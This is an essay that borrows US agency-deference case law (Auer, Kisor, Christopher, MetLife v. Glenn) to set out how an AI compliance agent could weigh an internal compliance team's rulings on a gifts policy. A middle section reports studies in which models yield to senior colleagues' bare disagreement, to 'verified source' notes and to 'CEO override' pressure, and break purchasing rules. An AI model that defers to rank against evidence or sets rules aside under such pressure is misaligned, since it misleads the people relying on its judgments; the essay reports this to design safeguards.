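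A reading first offered in litigation may still be reasonable, since an agency's lawyers will normally pick one that the text allows. But a lawyer trying to win a case doesn't choose among the possible readings with the experience and policy judgment that justify deference. So judges generally do not defer to a reading that first appears in a legal brief. The best-known exception is Auer v. Robbins, the case that gave Auer deference its name.

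### The brief in *Auer*

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), St. Louis police sergeants and a lieutenant sued for overtime pay. The case raised the question that had divided the appeals courts, when pay is "subject to" disciplinary deductions. The police manual listed 58 violations with a range of penalties, including loss of pay. The police did not generally dock officers' pay, although one sergeant had lost some. The officers argued that the possibility of a deduction was enough to keep their pay from counting as a salary.

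The justices asked the Labor Department for its view, and it replied in an amicus brief, a brief from someone who isn't a party to the case. The department said pay was "subject to" deductions only if the employer actually made them or had a policy that created a "significant likelihood" of them. The manual created no such likelihood, so the officers lost. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted the reading even though it came in a brief. The department wasn't defending its past actions, and there was "simply no reason to suspect" that the reading did not reflect its considered judgment.

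The officers had sued in 1988, and the department gave this reading about eight years later, in the last round of the case. The reading survived despite its timing because the department had no past action of its own to defend and spoke only when the justices asked. Scalia's wording also means that judges accept a reading as considered unless they have a reason to doubt it.

A party can't cast doubt on whether a reading reflects fair and considered judgment merely by alleging a bad motive. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Talk America, Inc. v. Michigan Bell Telephone Co.* (2011), AT&T suggested that the Federal Communications Commission was using one legal provision to impose a duty that courts had stopped it from imposing under another. The justices disagreed and deferred to the Commission. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Court refused to defer to a reading from Labor Department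 briefs, mainly because the industry had no fair warning of it. But according to Herz's *Dilution of Auer Deference*, the Court still accepted that a brief can earn deference.

### MetLife's two positions

American benefits law also addresses what counts as a reason for doubt. *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008, reproduced on FindLaw) concerned a plan administrator that had the interpretive power *Firestone* requires and also paid the claims.

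MetLife decided which Sears employees qualified for long-term disability benefits and paid those benefits itself. Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a serious heart condition, received them for 24 months. During that time MetLife sent her to a law firm that helped her convince the Social Security Administration that she could not do any job. Three-quarters of her backdated Social Security money went to MetLife and the rest to the lawyers. MetLife then decided that she could do sedentary work and denied her further benefits.

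The justices held that MetLife's double role was a conflict of interest, but they did not tell judges to stop deferring. A judge weighs the conflict with the other factors, and it can decide the case when those are closely balanced. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and it can count for almost nothing if the insurer separates the staff who decide claims from the people who watch its finances, or penalizes wrong decisions whichever side they favor.

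In Glenn's case the conflict alone would probably not have been enough. The appeals court relied more on MetLife's conduct, and the justices found nothing improper in the court's doing so. MetLife had taken two seemingly inconsistent positions, each of which saved it money, and had not given its own experts all the medical evidence.

MetLife also pointed out that an employer who sets up such an arrangement knows about the conflict and accepts it. The justices answered that this acceptance lets a conflicted person do the job but doesn't stop a judge from taking the conflict into account. The same reasoning applies when a board puts its compliance team under the director who runs purchasing. The board may have good reasons, and an agent shouldn't object to the arrangement, but the agent should still notice when one of the team's rulings helps the purchasing department.

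The US Justice Department asks about such arrangements when it investigates a company. The September 2024 edition of its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells prosecutors to consider whether compliance staff have enough seniority, resources and autonomy from management, for example through direct access to the board or its audit committee. The guidance doesn't address whose reading of a policy should prevail. Its questions are still useful here, because a company can answer them once and tell its agents whom the compliance team reports to, who sets its pay, and who can overrule it.

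### Signs in the record

No court has published a list of signs for company rulings, but the cases suggest some that an agent could look up:

- **The request.** Tickets usually show when someone asked for the ruling and who it was. A buyer who asks before the conference is a better sign than a director who asks after it.
- **Who gains.** The issuer may benefit from the ruling directly, or her manager may.
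- **The reasons.** A ruling on speakers' passes should deal with the words "fair value in return". An entry that reads "speaker passes are fine" doesn't show that anyone looked at the policy.
- **Earlier rulings.** The compliance team may change its mind, but a team that has thought about the change will normally mention the ruling it is replacing.
- **Review.** A signature from the policy owner, or from a lawyer outside the department concerned, makes it less likely that one person's interest produced the ruling.

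The agent should weigh these factors together, as judges weigh a conflict of interest alongside other factors under MetLife v. Glenn. Rejecting every ruling issued after a dispute began would exclude most rulings, because people usually notice a gap in a policy when a case arises that the policy doesn't cover. Missing reasons matter little when the compliance team answers a routine question in which nobody has a stake, but much more when the ruling clears the boss of the person who issued it.

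### The day after

In one version of the conference pass case, the register has no earlier entry on the subject. On Monday an internal auditor finds that a senior buyer attended a vendor's conference on a free $600 pass and never disclosed the pass. On Tuesday the chief compliance officer publishes a new entry: "A speaker's pass is not a gift, because the talk is fair value in return." She and the buyer report to the same director.

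The entry meets every test so far. It adopts the reading that favors buyers, which the policy's words support at least as well as the stricter one. The right officer signed it and put it in the right place, and her team deals with the subject every week. She didn't take the pass herself, but she may be defending a colleague who did, or sparing their shared director some embarrassment. The entry gives its reasoning in a single clause, which makes the same argument the buyer himself would make.

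Evidence from before Monday would best support the team's reading. The ticket system might show that another buyer raised the question in March and that the team promised a general ruling, or it might hold a draft from April. Nobody had anything to protect then, and if the system sets the dates automatically, they can't be changed later. It would also help if the auditor who found the pass had asked the compliance team whether it was a gift. That would resemble *Auer*, because the auditor has no stake in the answer and the team would have spoken only when asked.

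If the entry covered only future passes and left the senior buyer's case to an ethics panel, it would do little for him, and most of the suspicion would disappear. If the team also went back to the junior employees whose passes it had refused, that would further suggest it meant the reading to apply to everyone.

If none of that works, the agent can ask the policy owner to confirm the entry, which takes one message. If she confirms it, the compliance officer's motives no longer matter, provided that she doesn't answer to the same director. Without accusing anyone, the agent can write that the entry appeared one day after the case it would resolve and that the agent has found no earlier request, then ask whether the entry reflects how she reads the policy.

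Until it hears back, the agent should give the entry only persuasive weight. It can hold the next speaker's pass for a day or two, and it should leave the senior buyer's case alone unless someone has assigned it to the agent.

### What rank does to a model

To use these signs, an agent has to notice when a speaker has an interest and ask for reasons when the speaker has only rank. The evidence suggests that current models are much better at noticing interests than at asking for reasons.

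Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had models play a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. In one case the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for unpaid customer bills, while the audit team expected at least $1.9 million. After the model gave its own estimate, a message told it that one of four people considered the estimate too high or too low: the engagement partner (the senior auditor in charge), a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the manufacturer's chief financial officer. The message offered no argument or new information.

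Wang ran this on twelve model settings, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. Disagreement alone from the partner shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve. The colleague and the outside reviewer each did so in seven, although the colleague's count drops to three under a stricter statistical correction. The financial officer mostly failed to change the estimates. When he pushed for the manufacturer's lower figure, no GPT-6 setting ever lowered its estimate, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. The models also revised less when the partner mentioned a coming promotion or the financial officer mentioned a possible job, and they named the offer as a threat to their independence.

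The effect varied widely between models. The partner moved Sonnet 5.5 about 24 points further than a neutral request to confirm did, where 100 points is the full gap between the manufacturer's figure and the audit team's. GPT-6 Astra moved by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

A compliance officer looks more like the partner than the client, because she is a senior colleague and her ruling doesn't show that she reports to the buyer's director. A model that would recognize a client's self-interest may therefore accept Tuesday's entry without question, unless the company tells it who reports to whom.

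Wang also found that the GPT-6 settings and Opus shifted almost only toward the more conservative estimate. An agent with that habit would resist an unexplained lenient ruling but accept an unexplained strict one. But people can contrive strict rulings too. If the compliance team declares that speakers' passes are gifts the day after a buyer files a complaint about the team, the agent should ask the same questions about that entry.

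Part of the effect seems to come from titles. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with people against the evidence, grows with the person's socially recognized rank, from first-year medical student to board-certified physician. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 yielded more as it became less sure of its answer, and that the increase was steeper when the user claimed expertise. An agent at this stage has already found the policy ambiguous, so it is likely to be unsure.

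The form of a ruling also matters, because it often reaches the agent as a retrieved document. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. It misled most models more than a user who claimed to be an expert and endorsed the same wrong answer, so training a model not to flatter users may not fix the problem. Neither swayed Gemini 3.1 Pro. An entry in an official register looks a lot like a verified source, though these percentages don't carry over to company policies because an ambiguous clause, unlike a trivia question, has no right answer.

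Repeating a claim adds pressure to accept it without adding reasons. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested five small open models, and even the most resistant deferred to a wrong claim 61–62% of the time when several authorities backed it, compared with 34–46% when only one did. All five also deferred more when the claim came at the end of the prompt. This is a problem for an agent that lists the reasonable readings before it looks at the compliance team's ruling, because it will read the ruling last.

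A company can avoid much of this problem by splitting the work. The program that looks up a ruling's issuer in the register can also check whether the issuer reports to anyone whose case the ruling affects. A separate model call can then read the ruling's reasons, with names and titles removed, and compare them with the list of readings the agent saved earlier. Nobody appears to have tested this on compliance rulings, but it would at least keep the officer's rank out of the comparison, where it has no bearing.

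Direct pressure from managers is a cruder version of the same problem. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) reports that claims such as "CEO override" cut models' compliance with rules by nearly 49% on average, though the models included older ones such as Claude 3.5. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a purchasing agent, with a rule that favored certified vendors who cost almost twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and managers' demands were among the pressures that led models to break the rule. In 96% of the more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. So the agent's log will usually show which rule it set aside, and a company should have someone read it.

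### Judging the record

Employees could reasonably object to software that judges whether the chief compliance officer acted in good faith. A wrong suspicion insults an honest officer. If staff know the agent is looking for motives, they may also stop putting things in writing, which would leave the agent without records it needs.

There is also little reason to think that models read motives well. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models with more than 800 people who rated the motives in the same scenario, and found that the models saw less malice and more virtue than people did. If *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) is right that models can judge an act much as people do while disagreeing with them about why someone did it, then agreement on the verdict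 doesn't show that a model has read the motive well. An agent that tried to infer the officer's motives would probably think too well of her, and could still be unfair to somebody else.

To meet this objection, the agent should examine the record and not the officer's motives. It asks whether a request came before the dispute and whether the reasons address the policy's words. It can answer both questions without knowing why the officer signed the entry. In *Auer*, the justices likewise looked at the circumstances of the brief without questioning the officials behind it. The agent should also use only the register, the tickets and the reporting lines. Searching colleagues' email might turn up better evidence, but it would justify the objection.

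Tests based on the record can give the wrong result in both directions. An honest ruling that the team wrote in a hurry can fail, and the agent then has to ask the policy owner. A self-serving ruling can pass if its author knows what the tests look for, because she can have a model draft plausible reasons and find a friendly colleague to review them. This gap is narrower than it looks, because published reasons bind their author to some extent. Once the compliance officer has written that a talk is fair value, the next junior employee who gives one can quote her. Finding out whether she wrote the ruling to protect a colleague is a job for internal audit, which can interview people and hear her side.

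## Unfair surprise

A compliance team can think a ruling through and publish it properly, yet still treat people unfairly by applying it to things they did before it existed. Under *Kisor*, a judge may not defer to a new reading that causes unfair surprise. Unlike the other conditions, this one applies even when the agency has every qualification that normally earns deference, because the Supreme Court treated a lack of "fair warning" as outweighing them.

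The justices described two ways an agency can cause surprise. It may replace one reading of a rule with another, which hurts people who followed the old one. Or it may announce a reading that makes people liable for a long-standing practice it had previously left alone.

### Ninety thousand drug representatives

The *Kisor* opinion took its example of liability for a long-standing practice from an earlier U.S. Supreme Court case, *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012). American employers must pay many workers time and a half for hours beyond 40 a week, but an "outside salesman" is exempt. The Court had to decide whether that exemption covers "detailers", who visit doctors on behalf of drug companies. Patients buy prescription drugs from pharmacies, so the most a detailer can usually get from a doctor is a nonbinding commitment to prescribe the drug in appropriate cases.

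Michael Christopher and Frank Buchanan did this job for about four years from 2003. They spent about 40 hours a week visiting doctors and another 10 to 20 on events, email and other tasks. Each earned a little over $70,000 a year, without overtime. They sued for back pay and damages, lost, and asked the trial judge to reconsider, citing a brief the Labor Department had filed in a similar case in 2009. The department argued there that a sale requires a "consummated transaction" directly involving the employee. After the Supreme Court took their case, the department switched to a test requiring the employee to transfer title to the goods.

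Five justices refused to defer. Drug companies had employed detailers in much the same role since at least the 1950s, had long treated them as exempt, and by then employed about 90,000 of them. The department had never brought an enforcement action over the practice or suggested that it was unlawful. Its regulations gave no clear warning either. They defined a sale to include any "other disposition", and the department had explained that an employee need only make a sale "in some sense". Deferring would have created "potentially massive liability" for work done well before 2009.

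The majority conceded that agencies leave practices alone for many reasons unrelated to whether they are lawful. But the workforce was so large, and the department's silence so long, that it could find no plausible explanation except that the department had accepted the practice. The majority thought it fair to expect companies to follow a reading once an agency announces it, but not to make them guess it in advance and hold them liable if they guess wrong.

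Unfair surprise removes a reason to accept a reading, but the surprised party can still lose. After refusing to defer, the majority had to interpret the rules itself. It gave the department's reading only persuasive weight and found it weak, because the statute counts a "consignment for sale" as a sale and a consignment doesn't transfer title. It concluded that detailers are outside salesmen. The four dissenters, including Kagan, also gave the department's view no special weight because it had kept shifting, but they thought that the pharmacist makes the sale. With one more vote for the dissent, the drug companies could have faced the same liability without any deference to the department.

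### Evelyn Coke's overtime

In *Long Island Care At Home, Ltd. v. Coke* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the Labor Department's reading of its own regulations even though the department might have held a different one before. Evelyn Coke looked after elderly and infirm people for a home-care company and sued it for minimum and overtime wages. The law exempted "companionship services", but two of the department's regulations conflicted. One extended the exemption to companions who work for an outside agency. The other defined domestic service as work in the home of the person who employs the worker, which would leave agency workers like Coke outside the exemption.

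She sued in April 2002. In December 2005 the department issued a memorandum to its staff defending the regulation that exempted the agencies, according to *Long Island at Home, Ltd. v. Coke*, a commentary on the case by Dreiband, a law-firm partner. He warned that parties to other lawsuits would now ask the department for helpful guidance while their cases were pending.

The justices saw little risk of unfair surprise because the department had publicly proposed a different reading and invited comments before settling on its present one, so anyone affected could see that the question was open. Unlike in *Christopher*, accepting the department's reading left companies' obligations unchanged and created no new liability for past conduct, because the department had treated the home-care regulation as binding for thirty years. Coke lost the wages she claimed, but the regulation she challenged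 dated from 1975.

The Sixth Circuit's *U.S. Dep't of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services* (2026) recounts that the department reversed its policy in 2013, publishing a regulation that ended the exemption for home-care companies starting in 2015. The court upheld the regulation in a dispute over overtime from 2018 to 2021, by which time the company had had years to adjust. A change that large should be made in the rule itself, with a starting date.

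### When a change is unfair

A compliance team must be able to change its mind, or the company would be stuck with the team's first guess. Notice & Comment describes a separate doctrine that also lets agencies change policy if they explain the change, show that they know they are making one, and consider serious reliance on the old policy.

Judges still rarely defer to a reading that contradicts an earlier one. This may be partly because lawsuits usually concern past conduct, so a changed reading often takes someone by surprise. An AI agent mostly handles new requests, so it makes sense for a company to consider surprise separately for each use of a ruling, and to let a ruling govern new cases even if it can't fairly govern old ones. This split is a proposal for companies that *Kisor* doesn't spell out, but it follows the distinction in *Christopher* between following an announced reading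 and guessing it in advance.

The agent can ask who relied on the earlier position, what they relied on, whether that was reasonable, and what they would lose. In *Christopher*, the drug companies relied on decades of official silence. This was reasonable because the regulations could be read their way, and the companies could have owed years of back pay.

People can reasonably rely on statements that can't settle what a policy means. A buyer who asked a compliance analyst by chat in February whether she could accept a pass, and accepted it after the analyst said yes, acted as a careful employee would. The agent should count the analyst's message as evidence of the buyer's reliance, even though it isn't an official position.

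### Three years of conference passes

Suppose the company has approved 60 free passes for speakers over the past three years, at $600 each, and the register has no entry on the subject. On 1 June the chief compliance officer publishes a ruling that these passes are gifts, because her team has seen vendors use them to influence purchasing. The ruling meets all the other conditions.

On 10 June a buyer discloses that she has been offered a pass to a September conference. She may be disappointed, but she has given up nothing because of the old practice. The agent should adopt the ruling and refuse the pass.

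Then the compliance team tells the agent to recover $600 from each employee who accepted a pass in the past three years, $36,000 in total. Those employees disclosed their passes and received approval. They can't return a pass to a conference that is over, and if the company had refused in time, they could have stayed home or asked their departments to pay. The ruling fails the test when it is used to recover money for past passes. The agent should hold the recovery and refer it to the policy owner, while continuing to apply the ruling to new offers.

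Without deference, the agent has to judge the old passes on its own reading of the policy, and the words "fair value in return" support the buyers at least as well as the compliance team. So it has no good reason to call those passes violations. The $150 bottle of wine is different, even if managers had approved such bottles for years, because the policy's definition of value already put it over the limit. A ruling that enforces the limit is therefore not a new reading. An employee who had approval for the bottle could still fairly complain about being asked to pay, but her complaint would be about the company's conduct, and the policy owner should decide what to do about it.

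Some cases involve a past approval and a future event. A buyer who accepted a pass in April, with approval, may still hold it in June for a conference in September. Returning it does her little harm unless she has bought a flight she can't cancel. The compliance officer could prevent the problem by writing in the entry that the ruling applies only to offers received after 1 June. If the officer hasn't done so, the agent should ask her what she intended before it cancels an approval.

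An agent can also apply a ruling to the past even when nobody has told it to collect money. Suppose an auditor asks in July for a list of all gifts above $100 that employees accepted since 2023. If the agent applies the June ruling to every year, it will list 60 people for passes that the company approved. The agent should classify each pass under the reading in force when the employee accepted it, or list the passes separately with a note about the change.

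### Harder cases

A ruling that only loosens a policy seldom causes unfair surprise. If the company refused speakers' passes for three years and now allows them, nobody faces a penalty for having declined one. An employee who paid $600 of her own money to attend may feel cheated, and the company might choose to reimburse her, but she loses nothing under the new ruling. Loosening can still hurt people whom the policy protects. If the company had told its suppliers not to offer passes, a vendor that obeyed could be at a disadvantage to a rival that was ready to offer them as soon as the rule changed. The agent should then ask the policy owner whether suppliers need notice first.

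An employee who knew a change was coming has a weaker claim, but the kind of notice matters. If the compliance team announces in April that passes will count as gifts from 1 June, an employee who accepts one in May has reasonably relied on the date the team chose. If the team instead announces that it is reviewing whether passes are allowed at all, she accepts one at some risk. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the 1975 home-care regulation. The Labor Department had first proposed to leave some agency workers outside the exemption, then dropped the idea. The justices held that people could have foreseen this, because a proposal shows that an agency is still deciding.

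Americare's owner had more specific warning. According to the Sixth Circuit, at least one lawyer advised him in early 2018 to pay overtime, and by July he was paying it at another company he owned. An AI agent will seldom have evidence that clear. It can see that the company sent a buyer a notice on 3 April, but not whether she read it or heard a rumor before then. It should rely on the notices and treat employees who received the same notice alike.

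The hardest case is a practice that the agent itself created. Suppose the agent approved all 60 passes and nobody on the compliance team looked at them. The employees' reliance on those approvals is still as reasonable as if a manager had signed them, because they asked through the company's own system. The exception is an employee who learned which wording gets a disclosure approved and described a free pass as "speaker materials".

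However, the approvals are poor evidence of what the policy means. In *Christopher*, the Labor Department's silence counted against it because the industry's practice was well known, but a compliance team that never saw the approvals has not accepted them by staying silent. If the agent cited its 60 approvals as a reason to reject the June ruling for new offers, any early mistake would become a reason to repeat it, and each further approval would strengthen that reason. The agent should use its approvals only to identify who relied on them, and should tell the policy owner that it made them without human review.

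### The records an agent needs

To run this test, the agent needs three kinds of record. The register must keep replaced rulings, with their start and end dates, because a register of only current entries can't show what an employee could have read last year. Approvals must show who or what gave them, when, and what the employee disclosed. Notices must show their date and recipients. The agent can then do most of the checking by comparing dates.

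Many companies won't have all of this. If the register has no earlier ruling, the team may still have taken a position by email, so the agent should search the approvals and ask the affected employees what they were told. If it finds no record of a notice, it should assume that nobody sent one, because the company, not the employee, controls those records.

Gaps in the records are rarely a reason to delay applying a ruling to new offers, but they are a reason to postpone any recovery, penalty or disciplinary note about past ones until the policy owner answers. The vendor spent the $600 long ago, and the company loses almost nothing by waiting another week.

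### Whose job is fairness?

Someone could object that fairness to staff is a matter for managers. The agent doesn't know whether the company promised anything in a staff meeting, what the employment contracts allow, or how much resentment 60 repayment demands would cause. A compliance officer who has weighed all that and decided to recover the money might reasonably resent a lecture on fairness from the agent.

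The objection is right about who should decide. But the agent would carry out the decision, and automation removes a check that companies seldom notice they have. A payroll clerk with 60 deductions to enter would probably ask whether they were really intended. People are also less likely to reopen old cases when that means reading three years of disclosures. An agent can search them all and issue the demands in minutes, perhaps because it adopted a ruling whose author was thinking only of next year's conferences.

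The agent's role is only to notice when a ruling would penalize people for what they did before it existed, and to ask before acting. If the policy owner has the authority and still wants the money back, she can order the recovery in her own name once the legal department confirms that the company may collect it. The agent should then record the recovery as her decision and leave the old approvals in the file unchanged.

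## How the conditions have worked in court

An AI agent that used the *Kisor* conditions would be doing a judge's job, so it matters whether judges apply them consistently. The best evidence comes from *Stare Decisis and the Missing Administrability Inquiry*, published in December 2025, for which the law professors Hammond and Walker read all 991 decisions on the legal database Westlaw that cited *Kisor* in its first five years.

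In 466 of those decisions, a court reviewed an agency's reading of a regulation. Federal appeals courts issued 182 of them and federal trial courts 224, and the rest came from specialized federal tribunals and state courts. Research assistants coded each decision for 47 variables, such as the agency involved, the conditions the judge mentioned and who won. The professors then checked every decision and passed the doubtful ones to each other.

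Agencies won 57.5% of the 466 cases. Studies of Auer deference in the years before *Kisor* had put the figure between 71% and 82%. Hammond and Walker warn against crediting *Kisor* with the drop, because the earlier researchers coded their cases differently, and agencies and their opponents may have changed which disputes they took to court as judges grew more skeptical.

### Where the judges stopped

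Judges mentioned the ambiguity condition in 88.4% of the cases. They found the regulation clear in about two-thirds of those and ambiguous in the rest, roughly 140 cases. They deferred to the agency in 114 cases, about a quarter of all the cases. Only about one in five decisions mentioned official position, and similar shares mentioned expertise and fair and considered judgment.

Those low figures are partly justified, because a judge who finds a regulation clear has no reason to consider the other conditions, and a judge who refuses to defer needs only one failed condition. But a judge who defers should address every condition, because the agency's reading has to meet them all. Hammond and Walker count five, treating unfair surprise as part of fair and considered judgment, and found that judges addressed all five in only 48 of the 114 cases. They counted a condition as addressed even if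 the judge merely noted that nobody disputed it.

In 66 cases, a judge deferred after skipping at least one condition. A federal trial court in North Carolina discussed the conditions at length but left out expertise. In 2021, a California trial judge simply quoted the 1945 "controlling weight" formula that *Kisor* was supposed to have limited.

Agencies won 84.4% of cases when the judge found the regulation ambiguous, against 51.7% when the judge found it clear. Perhaps most agency readings of ambiguous regulations are official, expert and considered. Or perhaps judges who find a regulation unclear are already inclined to side with the agency, and treat the remaining conditions as a formality. The percentages fit either explanation, but the 66 incomplete decisions make the second hard to dismiss.

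This is a problem for an AI agent, because it is least reliable at applying the condition that decides most cases. Skipped conditions are much easier to prevent. A program can refuse to mark a ruling as adopted until the agent has entered a finding for each condition, a requirement nobody can impose on a federal judge.

### Different courts, different results

Agencies won 72% of their cases in the D.C. Circuit, about two-thirds in the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits, a third in the Seventh and about one in eight in the Fourth. These differences are hard to interpret because the Fourth and Seventh Circuits each supplied fewer than ten cases, and circuits don't hear the same disputes. The Labor Department won only 36% of its 59 cases, while the Social Security Administration won all 13 of its cases. A circuit that heard mostly wage disputes could have a low agency win rate even if its judges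 used the same method as judges elsewhere.

Disagreements about the same text are better evidence. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits gave conflicting meanings to "applicable requirements" under the Clean Air Act, and two of the three judges who heard Kisor's own appeal changed their minds about whether "relevant" was ambiguous, while the third did not. Judges also disagreed about how *Kisor* had affected Auer deference. In 2020 the First Circuit described the decision as "reaffirming and clarifying" the doctrine, and a week later the Eighth Circuit called the doctrine "substantially restricted, if not all but overruled".

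Some judges who reached the later conditions used them sensibly. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Environmental Protection Agency on a technical question about its renewable fuel program, citing the agency's expertise. A trial judge in Idaho refused to defer to the same agency on a procedural requirement of the Clean Water Act, because judges deal with procedure all the time. The Second Circuit refused to defer to the Board of Immigration Appeals because the Board had read the same regulation in conflicting ways, so its latest reading was neither official nor considered. An AI agent with the right records could probably have reached the same three results.

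The ambiguity condition is harder because *Kisor* requires judges to read thoroughly but doesn't specify how much better one reading must be before the other stops being reasonable. Suppose two judges have studied the same regulation and both give the agency's reading a one-in-four chance of being right. One calls the regulation ambiguous and the other calls it clear. More study won't resolve this, because they disagree only about where to draw the line.

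A company can draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable readings for its own agents, and worked examples would probably do this better than a percentage. For instance, "retail price" could mean either a bottle's $110 list price or the $95 a discount chain charges, so it is ambiguous, but it can't mean the $90 a vendor paid wholesale. A few dozen such examples, chosen by the policy owner, would give every copy of the agent the same idea of what counts as reasonable. Federal courts have to develop their examples one lawsuit at a time, in thirteen circuits that don't bind each other.

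### "New and nebulous"

In his separate opinion in *Kisor*, Justice Gorsuch complained of "so many new and nebulous qualifications and limitations" and predicted that they would force lower courts and litigants through "needless and perplexing new hoops". Even before *Kisor*, he wrote, the Supreme Court had never explained how reasonable an agency's reading had to be, and lower courts had drawn that line in very different places. He also objected to making the Federal Circuit decide the case again under a "far less determinate" version of *Auer*, when in his view its only mistake was following the old one faithfully. He would have let it give its own best reading of the regulation.

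The majority answered this only indirectly. It held that agencies and their statements vary too much for any single presumption or exhaustive test to fit them all. It noted that Kisor's lawyers had not called the doctrine "unworkable", one of the usual grounds for overruling a precedent. Abandoning deference would also let people reopen any dispute that a court had settled by deferring, and the government's lawyer agreed that this would put every such regulation back into litigation. Congress could also end the practice at any time. In a footnote, the majority said that nobody should look for the doctrine's limits in the opinions that agreed only with the result, but twenty lower-court decisions still quoted Gorsuch.

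These are reasons to keep the old doctrine, but they don't show that judges can apply the new conditions. Hammond and Walker think this failure is common, because lawyers who want a precedent overruled explain why it works badly but rarely whether its replacement would work better. Hammond and Walker want the Supreme Court to require anyone seeking to overturn a precedent to address that question.

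They judge the *Kisor* test "notably unworkable" in the lower courts, but admit that this is an impression. They didn't code any decisions from before *Kisor*, so they can't say how consistent judges used to be. They also think Gorsuch's preferred alternative, which gives agencies' readings only persuasive weight, would be harder to apply consistently, since each judge decides how persuasive a reading is. Justice Scalia made a similar point about deference on statutes in 2013, warning that if thirteen appeals courts weighed all the circumstances of each case, nobody could predict which agency rules would bind.

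A company running many copies of an agent has the same trade-off. Telling every copy to adopt whatever the compliance team rules would be the most consistent approach, but the copies would then accept a $1,000 gift limit that the board never approved. Giving the rulings only persuasive weight avoids that mistake but leaves each copy to decide for itself. The *Kisor* conditions fall somewhere in between, and the company can test how well its agents handle them. It could have several copies apply the conditions to thirty old compliance rulings and record how often they disagree and at which condition. The company should do this before the agent starts work, because the copies might, for example, disagree for half the rulings about whether the policy is ambiguous.

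### How far apart the two sides are

Chief Justice Roberts doubted that deference would often change a result, because the majority's conditions for it "have much in common" with Justice Gorsuch's reasons for finding an agency persuasive. Justice Kavanaugh predicted that judges would "almost always" find a best reading, which would leave them no need to defer.

Hammond and Walker tried to test this by coding which justice's approach each decision most resembled. Kavanaugh's matched 58.6% of the cases and Kagan's 37.3%, while Roberts's and Gorsuch's matched less than 2% each. Kavanaugh's lead is less striking than it looks, because they assigned him every case that ended at the ambiguity condition, and a judge following Kagan's majority opinion would also stop there if the regulation were clear. His share shows that most cases end early. Judges found the regulation clear in two-thirds of the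 cases that raised the question, well short of "almost always".

Roberts's claim is harder to check, because judges who defer seldom record how they would have ruled without deferring. The Ninth Circuit did in one case, remarking that the result would be the same either way.

Unlike courts, an AI agent could record its own best reading of a policy before it sees a compliance ruling. The company could then count how often adopting the ruling changed the answer. If that happened in 3 cases out of 200, the company might decide that the conditions aren't worth the trouble and that giving rulings only persuasive weight would work nearly as well. If it happened in 60, somebody should review those cases. The review might show that the compliance team knows things the agent doesn't, that the agent reads policies badly, or that the team's rulings have drifted from what the board wrote.

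### *Loper Bright* and a pistol magazine

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overturned *Chevron*, the forty-year-old precedent that had courts defer to agencies' readings of statutes. It did not overrule *Kisor*, and courts can still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations. Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion in *Loper Bright*, had been careful in *Kisor* to treat the two kinds of deference as separate questions.

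Many lawyers doubt that the separation will last. Walker wrote in Notice & Comment's *New Paper on Kisor, Stare Decisis, and Administrability* that *Loper Bright* "likely spells the end of Auer deference in the near future". It is a little odd for judges to accept an agency's reading of its own rules if they must decide for themselves what Congress meant.

The next indication of how the conditions work will come from a criminal case. The US Sentencing Commission writes guidelines that federal judges consult in sentencing, and it publishes commentary explaining them. In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court applied the 1945 formula to that commentary, which made deference almost automatic. Since *Kisor*, courts have disagreed about whether its conditions also apply to the commentary.

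Kendrick Beaird received six years for possessing a gun as a felon after he was found with an unloaded Glock pistol, according to The Western Journal's *How 1 Single Gun Magazine Could Soon Lead SCOTUS to Upend How...*. The judge increased the sentence because the Sentencing Guidelines commentary defines a "large capacity" magazine as one holding more than 15 rounds. The Fifth Circuit held that *Stinson* still required deference to the commentary.

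The docket of *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025) shows that the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026 to decide whether *Stinson* "still correctly states the rule". The government agreed with Beaird on that question, so the justices appointed a private lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend *Stinson*. They heard argument on 13 October 2026, and the docket has no later entry, so the case is undecided.

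Press accounts of the argument suggest that *Stinson* may do better than the parties hoped. *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* (Bantz, 2026) reported that the justices seemed skeptical of ending deference to the commentary, and that some wondered whether thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences. The same worry about reopening old disputes helped save Auer deference in 2019. *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* (Buehler, 2026) reported that Gorsuch feared a ruling for the commentary would leave a "pretty big hole" in the rejection of deference, but that his colleagues seemed less troubled. However, questions at argument are a poor guide to votes.

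Someone has to set a number for "large" in *Beaird*, just as someone has to set one for "modest" hospitality in a gifts policy. The dispute is about whether the Commission may do that in a note instead of in the guideline itself.

### If *Kisor* falls

If the justices overruled *Kisor*, a company that had borrowed its conditions would need to know why. Four justices, including Gorsuch, thought in 2019 that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to interpret regulations without deferring to agencies. A majority could adopt that view, or hold that the Constitution reserves interpretation to the courts. Neither reason would apply to an AI agent that approves expenses. A board that had authorized its chief compliance officer to interpret the gifts policy could leave that authority in place, because it would rest on the board's own decision rather than a presumption about what Congress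 intended.

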